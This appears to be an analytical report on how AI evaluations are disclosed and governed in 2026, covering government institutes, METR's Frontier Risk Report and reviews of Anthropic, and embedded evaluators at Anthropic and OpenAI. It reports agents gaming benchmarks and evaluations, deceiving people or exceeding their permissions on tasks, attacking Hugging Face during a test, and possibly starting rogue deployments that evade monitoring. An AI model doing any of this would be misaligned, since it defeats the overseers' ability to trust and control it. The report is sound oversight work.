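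When an institute tests in confidence, nobody outside it can find its mistakes. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath contained many errors even though capable people built them, and there is no reason to think government tests contain far fewer. If a faulty test leads an institute to call a dangerous model safe, the public may not find out until someone misuses the model.

Secrecy can also narrow the questions an institute asks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. AP compares AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison is imperfect because some AI test results, unlike crash data, could help people cause harm. But many would be harmless to publish, such as whether an agent books the right flight.

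None of the reasons for secrecy justifies hiding that a test took place. An institute could publish a register of every model it asked to test, with the version, the dates, the kind of access and whether the developer refused. Entries could wait until the model's release, to protect commercial plans. Developers may dislike having refusals on record, and a few might cooperate less. That risk seems worth taking, because a voluntary scheme gives the public little assurance if companies can withdraw from it unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

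### The international network

The UK and US institutes both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but, like the US centre before it, later dropped "safety" from its name. It describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluations. This narrower purpose may help to keep the group together, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to calculate a score.

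AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance that the network completed around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model marks the answers, and goes through the work in order, from choosing a test to finding faults in the results.

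Much of the advice deals with capability elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. An evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score is high may only have found settings that suit those particular questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
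- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the end and uses for the published score.

Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the marking, and compare a sample of automated marks with human judgements. They should check whether the model cheated, for example by searching for the answers online. If the model writes that it thinks it is being tested, they should report that alongside the score.

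The document doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes red teaming, expert assessments, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. These kinds of evidence would matter most in a decision about bioweapons or cyberattacks. The guidance would help a new firm run a multiple-choice test properly, but it would be much less useful for judging the US centre's secret work.

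Agents are largely out of scope too, although some of the advice applies to them. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told AP that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The network plans to give agents particular attention next.

### What the Canadian institute would publish

The network's members also published their own guidance on related questions, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance on what evaluators should share. The institute's default is to publish as much as possible, and even its minimum list, which includes the purpose of the test and any conflict of interest, calls for more detail than a typical announcement gives.

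When describing a test's purpose, the evaluator should specify what kind of user the test represents, since an ordinary customer and a skilled attacker may get very different results. When describing the method, the evaluator should supply the formula or code behind the score and, if another model did the marking, that model's version and instructions. The evaluator should also say when it wrote the questions, because the correct answers to some, such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", change over time.

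How much detail an institute should give also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

The Canadian institute then names three kinds of material to withhold and suggests what to publish instead:

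| Material to withhold | Reason | What readers can have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions and answers, for example about weapons or cyberattacks | Someone could follow them | How the evaluator created and checked the questions, with descriptive data and perhaps invented examples |
| Ways of getting past a model's safeguards | They amount to instructions for attackers | A general description of the test that doesn't reveal the technique |
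| Part of any test set | Developers may train on it, on purpose or by accident | The rest of the questions, and separate scores for the hidden part |

The institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of a test set, because developers can use even a few published questions to generate similar ones for training. It gives no figure and calls the amount an open question.

All three kinds concern the contents of a test. None would cover a developer's refusal to be tested, or a test's result unless it gave away a technique. The US centre's decision to stop publishing its reports therefore goes well beyond what a fellow member of the network recommends. But the guidance is not binding, and it leaves each evaluator to decide what is too dangerous to share, so an official who wanted to hide a bad result could claim that it revealed an attack method.

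### A score of 83 against a score of 87

The Canadian institute explains uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, gives these figures. If p is the score as a fraction, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

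For a rival that scores 87, the same formula gives 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the rival may not be better.

Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference between the models is real. It is better to work out the uncertainty of the difference. If the models had taken separate tests of 100 questions each, the standard error would be

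√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the rival's true lead could be anywhere from −6 to +14 points.

Usually, though, both models answer the same questions. An evaluator who has the mark for each question can set aside those that both models got right or both got wrong, since these don't favour either model. Let b be the number that only the rival got right, and c the number that only the first model got right. The rival's lead is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

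√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the test has 400 questions and the scores are again 83% and 87%, or 332 and 348 correct answers. From the totals alone, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.9 points, so the four-point lead could be due to chance. If the item-level results show that the rival solved 20 questions the first model missed, and the first model solved four the rival missed, the margin of error falls to about 2.4 points. The rival's lead is then between 1.6 and 6.4 points, and the rival is very probably the better model.

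This gain depends on the models tending to fail the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the split would be about 59 to 43, and the margin would stay at 4.9 points. Item-level results also can't make up for too few questions. In the original example of 100 questions, the clearest possible evidence of a difference would be the rival alone solving four questions and the first model alone solving none. Even if the models were equally good, four such questions would all favour the same model one time in eight, like four coin tosses landing the same way.

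Splitting a short test as the network advises makes it even less informative. If an evaluator keeps 30 of 100 questions for the final score and the model gets 25 of them right, the model still scores 83%, but the interval widens to 66–93%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small test would need more questions before following them.

Institutes could release such marks under coded labels even for dangerous tests, since "question 17: wrong" tells an attacker almost nothing.

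### An institute report against the minimum list

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check how much institutes have told readers. It proposes a standard account to accompany any evaluation. Evaluators would report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer or funder chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

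Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 by these standards, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The most recent report from a government institute was a joint UK–US evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The table shows its scores next to the closest items on the Canadian list, though the match is loose because the two use different categories.

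| Canadian minimum | Closest item in *Audit Cards* | o1 report | Average of 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the evaluators tested | 2 | 1.25 |
| Method | How they tested it | 1 | 1.15 |
| Model and settings | What they tested, plus access and resources | 2 and 1 | 1.25 and 0.35 |
| Limits and uncertainty | Limitations | 2 | 1.30 |
| Conflicts of interest | Integrity | 0 | 0.15 |

The institutes scored above average for describing the purpose, access and limitations of their work, and slightly below average for method and conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues assessed how thoroughly the report described the work, not the quality of the testing. A high score for limitations also doesn't guarantee that every result had a confidence interval. The report came out 19 months before the Canadian guidance, so the institutes could not have followed it.

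The zero is still a real failing. Government testers don't take fees from OpenAI, but they need its consent to test the next model. That gives them a reason to avoid offending it, and readers should be able to see the terms of the agreement to judge how strong that reason is. Few other evaluators did better, since only three of the 20 reports covered how evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those tended to describe people hired as a human comparison group.

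*Audit Cards* improves on the Canadian list by including access and time, which evaluators could leave out and still meet the Canadian minimum. Only seven of the 20 reports described the resources available. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only two, not including UK AISI's published approach, required or recommended such disclosure.

Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to state when a result stops being valid, for example after substantial further training. None of the 20 reports did so, although developers can change a model between testing and release. Staufer and colleagues leave open who should see sensitive details, a question that the Canadian institute's three audiences help to answer.

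The other two guides are more about how to run a test. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards institute, is the main basis for the network's document, which takes three aims for test design from it: fair comparison between models, similarity to real use, and reasonable cost. The NIST draft also covers agents, which the network's document leaves out. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 calls for the running time of each test but, like the Canadian list, not the number of days testers had with the model.

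## METR's assessment of four AI companies

Like the government institutes, METR can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses in detail whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. METR calls the exercise a pilot and reports that it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

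After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR had to correct people who thought it had "audited" the models. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the version that OpenAI released.

The 2026 report also assesses companies instead of single models, so that it can cover models that only a company's own staff use. METR (2025) had planned to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a public report on the whole industry.

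### From private tests to a public report

The assessment covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw chain of thought. METR also tested public models. To find out what agents could do, it used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Some agents that appeared to succeed had hacked the evaluation or cheated in other ways, so scores alone would have been misleading.

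The companies also gave METR information it could not get from tests, such as how they used and monitored agents, how fast their models were improving and what had gone wrong. METR concluded from details they shared about their models' architecture that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If they could, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would be of little use. The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained the chain of thought to look legible.

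METR had already used a standard list of such questions with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reprints the list. For example, METR asks the developer to confirm that nobody penalised the model for reasoning about deception, and that METR knows of every tool or setting that would improve the model's performance.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose and could have a fact removed or made anonymous. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings said that evaluators and companies tend to clash at this stage because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Companies also have reason to worry about leaks, since attackers stole one of METR's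 access keys in 2026. METR's *Updates* page says the key was for public models and that METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

Finally, METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR published the report on 19 May. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the pilot.

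### What METR found

METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Some of this evidence came from incidents companies reported privately, so it depends on what they noticed and chose to share. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied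 in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or evaded some of it.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### Leaving without notice

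Any company could withdraw from the pilot for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that it had withdrawn. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for approval, a company could read METR's findings about itself and then leave.

Letting companies leave after reading their private reports can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 100 companies take part and 20 have a serious problem. Half of those 20 leave after reading their reports, and 5% of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons. The published report then covers 86 companies, of which 10, or about 12%, have a problem. A reader who took them as typical would underestimate the true rate of 20%. Of the 14 companies that left, 10 (71%) have a problem, so news of a departure would be a strong warning. A pilot with four named companies is too small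 to estimate such rates, but the bias runs in the same direction.

One of METR's two main conclusions, that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, needs only examples from the remaining companies to support it, however many others left. The reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, is more vulnerable to companies leaving. If a company with unusually capable agents or poor monitoring had left, the report would be missing the case most likely to contradict that conclusion. METR would presumably have avoided a general claim that it knew to be false, but readers would have to take that on trust.

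There is no public evidence that any company left the pilot. METR lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the report, among the partners with which it has piloted "frontier risk assessments". This may well refer to separate work, and it doesn't show that Amazon joined or left this pilot. But outsiders can't tell whether any company left, because METR's terms allowed a departure to go undisclosed.

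The best argument for the option is that some companies might not have taken part without it, and a report that may be missing a company is better than no report. METR could keep most of that benefit by announcing the participants before it starts testing. A company could still leave for any reason, but readers would notice that it was missing.

### Redactions and good relations

METR marked redactions in the text only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these. Readers therefore can't tell how much supporting evidence is missing, although in METR's view none of the unmarked redactions would change the conclusions.

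METR is unusually frank that it didn't push harder because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. It says this influenced its decisions to offer a silent exit and to contest relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author would cut such claims, but METR mentions these cuts while explaining how its relationships affected its judgement, which suggests that it might have kept equally weak flattering claims.

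Companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, but it takes no payment for risk assessments, so money isn't the main source of this pressure. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is largely right for a voluntary scheme, though a company that wants the public to trust its safety claims also benefits from having METR's name on an assessment.

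METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made the companies more willing to share embarrassing facts, but regulators can tell from the report only that monitoring varied in quality, not which company's was worst.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own case

METR has also reviewed and criticised risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its own models is low. In October 2025, the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. The report def­ined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

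METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and found the redactions in the public version justified. It had seen the full text, an internal review by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. In judging the redactions, it considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the company. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in place. They mostly concerned training methods that competitors could copy.

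Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It included an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. METR could not verify this estimate directly, so it had to trust Anthropic. The public had to trust METR on this point because the estimate was redacted.

METR learned more from its follow-up questions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

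Anthropic corrected many other faults before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the final version listed 12, three of them significant. The corrections improved Anthropic's report, but readers saw a better argument than the one the company had originally considered good enough. METR changed its practice in 2026, when it published two versions of each of its next two reviews. It recommended the version that assessed Anthropic's report as METR had received it over the one that took account of revisions.

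The review of May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's tests of autonomy for them to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the survey's flaws:

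- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it impossible.
- Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their views, which could have pushed the results towards lower risk.
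- One of the five never gave a direct answer afterwards, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- The form described itself as a main input to "ruling out" the higher risk level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also found that the argument did not account for progress speeding up dangerously without full automation, which could happen if AI carried out all the experiments while humans still chose the direction of research.

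METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field since its release. METR's main finding was that Anthropic had not shown what it claimed, and a reader who saw only that METR "agreed" would have missed this.

An earlier review of Opus 4.6's sabotage risk followed the same pattern. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk was very low but not negligible, called several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to inform the decision to release it.

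Anthropic could have blocked the May review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had the same power over the first review of its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

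In November METR reviewed another part of the same report with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could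 help other developers go faster.

METR therefore had better access in November than in May, but outsiders were no better able to check its reasoning. Anyone can see why a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't show that a risk is very low, but most of the best evidence behind the November findings is secret.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which also reviews AI companies' safety work, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. One generates facts, for instance by testing a model or trying to break into a company's systems. The other analyses evidence, much of it reported by the company, to work out how much risk it implies. He classes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as analysis and the Frontier Risk Report as both.

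An evaluator that generates its own facts can show what a model did without relying on the company's word. METR, for example, didn't need to ask anyone whether agents had cheated on its challenges. Evaluators can also analyse evidence to show that an argument fails, as METR did with the survey, but this doesn't show that the facts in the argument are true. METR learned about the missing answer only because Anthropic mentioned it in correspondence.

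The Frontier Risk Report has the same limitation wherever METR relied on what companies told it. For example, the companies said they had not trained the reasoning to look legible, but Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 had been too confident. If one of the four companies made the same mistake in 2026, METR may have overestimated how well monitors would work. Shlegeris suspects that third parties should generate only a small share of the relevant facts, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both jobs. That may be right for most facts, but the 2025 episode is a good reason to independently check any statement that a conclusion depends on.

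An independent assessor also chooses what to assess. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose to focus on rogue deployments and defined what counted as one. In a review, METR starts from the company's definition of the risk and list of claims, though it can object to both. The advantage of a review is that each criticism applies to a named company and a specific argument, so the company can fix the fault and readers can see whether it did.

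Shlegeris uses "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for conclusions that rely on facts a report doesn't state. He finds only a little of it in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR withheld the names attached to some facts. METR's November work on Anthropic involved far more.

Missing evidence is also a problem for either format. If an assessor makes its best guess about what a company withholds, a company with surprisingly bad results benefits from withholding them. If the assessor assumes the worst, its ratings may be wrong, and people with inside knowledge will dismiss them. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a site that rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some Google DeepMind staff. The most useful approach is probably to publish the best guess with a list of what the company refused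 to disclose.

### How old the results were

METR needed far longer for each of these projects than the week or so that outside testers often get before a release, and readers received the results late.

| METR's publication | Models covered | Starting date | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sabotage review | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025, when METR received the draft | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
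| Second sabotage review | Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026, the date of Anthropic's report | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| First review on automated research | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 6 March 2026, when METR received extra evidence | 8 May 2026 | 63 |
| Frontier Risk Report | The four companies' best internal models | 16 February 2026, the start of the assessment period | 19 May 2026 | 92 |
| Misalignment review | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 |
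| Second review on automated research | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 |

The Frontier Risk Report appeared nine weeks after its assessment period ended, so it could not cover models finished in between. METR expected the risk to rise during those months. Testing internal models helped, because companies have them before the public does, but METR published its evaluation of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, just five weeks after the report came out. Anthropic also had newer models by the time METR published its reviews that autumn. METR had released its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

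A company can keep its argument from going out of date as quickly by stating in advance which later models it covers. Anthropic did so in 2025, and METR agreed that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1, although it needed redacted information to be sure. This works only while new models resemble the old ones. The May 2026 review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

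## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR based most of its reviews on material that companies chose to send. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months, can look for evidence the company didn't think to send or preferred to withhold. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to admit such evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access".

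Both companies had already given outside researchers access for short periods. A METR researcher had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and from 21 July to 11 August METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), the two researchers at OpenAI could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own that it had done so.

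Ordinary testing had come with tighter control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. The September pledges therefore raised the questions of how much evaluators would see and how much of it they could share. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations.

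### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- In the third, they get access close to that of an employee, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

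An evaluator therefore gains the freedom to criticise when moving from the first tier to the second, and most of the evidence when moving from the second to the third. The first move matters more to outsiders because, when an evaluator needs permission to publish, the public can't tell whether a good result is representative or was selected for publication, even if the work is excellent.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic made the announcement. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may prove as valuable as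 the hardware, because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction and describe what kind of material is missing, without revealing the material.

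If METR concluded that one of Anthropic's monitors would miss a certain kind of sabotage, and METR's reasoning depended on a detail of the model's design, Anthropic could make METR remove that detail. METR could then publish its conclusion, state that Anthropic had removed an architectural detail that supported it, and argue that the removal was unjustified. Readers would know roughly what the dispute was about, but they could not tell who was right. METR's right to object therefore works mainly by making poorly justified redactions embarrassing for Anthropic.

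News reports disagree about whether METR can see the excluded material. The later Reuters story lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same three categories as grounds for redaction, and mentions only "certain" architecture details. The difference matters little for customer data, since METR rarely needs to know who the customers are, but it matters a lot for architecture. METR relied on architecture details in its Frontier Risk Report to judge whether monitors that read the chain of thought can work, and an evaluator who can't see those details has to rely on the company's description of them.

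An evaluator who sees everything may still be unable to share much of it with readers, as with METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research. Even narrow categories of withheld information can include the most important facts.

Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and give partners more limited access and publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, that would cover model evaluations, attacks on Anthropic's safeguards, and tests of whether models behave as intended. It was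 also in talks with Hugging Face.

SecureBio could start in the second tier, with hazardous details added to the grounds for redaction. Anthropic could then have dangerous information removed from a report without being able to veto the report itself. There is a reasonable case for the first tier, because a careless sentence about biological weapons could do more harm than almost anything METR might publish. But that risk is a reason to review reports for hazardous details, and the first tier's approval requirement lets a company block a report for any reason.

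### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has a separate agreement with each assessor instead of general tiers. Each agreement defines a subject and provides the access that both parties consider necessary for it. According to wording quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this access can include versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord that several developers signed in September.

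Apollo has the longest assignment. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes both sides' descriptions of it. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
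3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim supports the second and third. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving detectable reasoning, then finding no sabotage in tests or daily use is much weaker evidence that none occurred. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and in each it will list the questions it could not assess. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones, as well as relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

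METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the model at relevant stages, read records of what the model did in training and tests, and see what the monitors reported. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have "preliminarily agreed" on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have yet to settle its scope.

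Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the task intended). OpenAI runs these evaluations on models after their main training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models with raw chains of thought, a selection of internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's safety documentation. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027.

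Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. An outside organisation that helps to fix a model during training does useful work, but if it later assesses that model, it is partly judging its own work.

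| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Six staff; systems roughly equivalent to those of internal risk teams | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can contest publicly |
| Second-tier evaluators at Anthropic | Set for each evaluator | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; redactions open to public challenge |
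| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty at Anthropic (early stage) | Evaluations, adversarial testing, intended behaviour | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, data, records and approved employees | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable; limits on using what employees say |
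| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and documents | Transluce controls the text; redactions; no results on internal-only models |
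| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public |

Transluce describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the work, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum standard. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

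Publishing every request and refusal is a good practice that other evaluators could copy. But Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model but only 60% in a newer internal one. The public report could give only the first figure, so readers would overestimate how well the tests work on new models, even if every sentence in the report were true. The board committee would know the second figure, which helps, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

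### What Apollo can repeat from conversations

Apollo can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might tell an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring logs and publish the finding if it found one. If the logs were missing or outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the story was true. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only that it had asked and been turned down.

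The rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong, especially about projects they know only secondhand, and an evaluator that published rumours would soon lose credibility. A formal attestation also makes the company responsible if the claim turns out to be false. METR's follow-up questions to Anthropic in 2025 showed how useful it can be to press for a careful answer.

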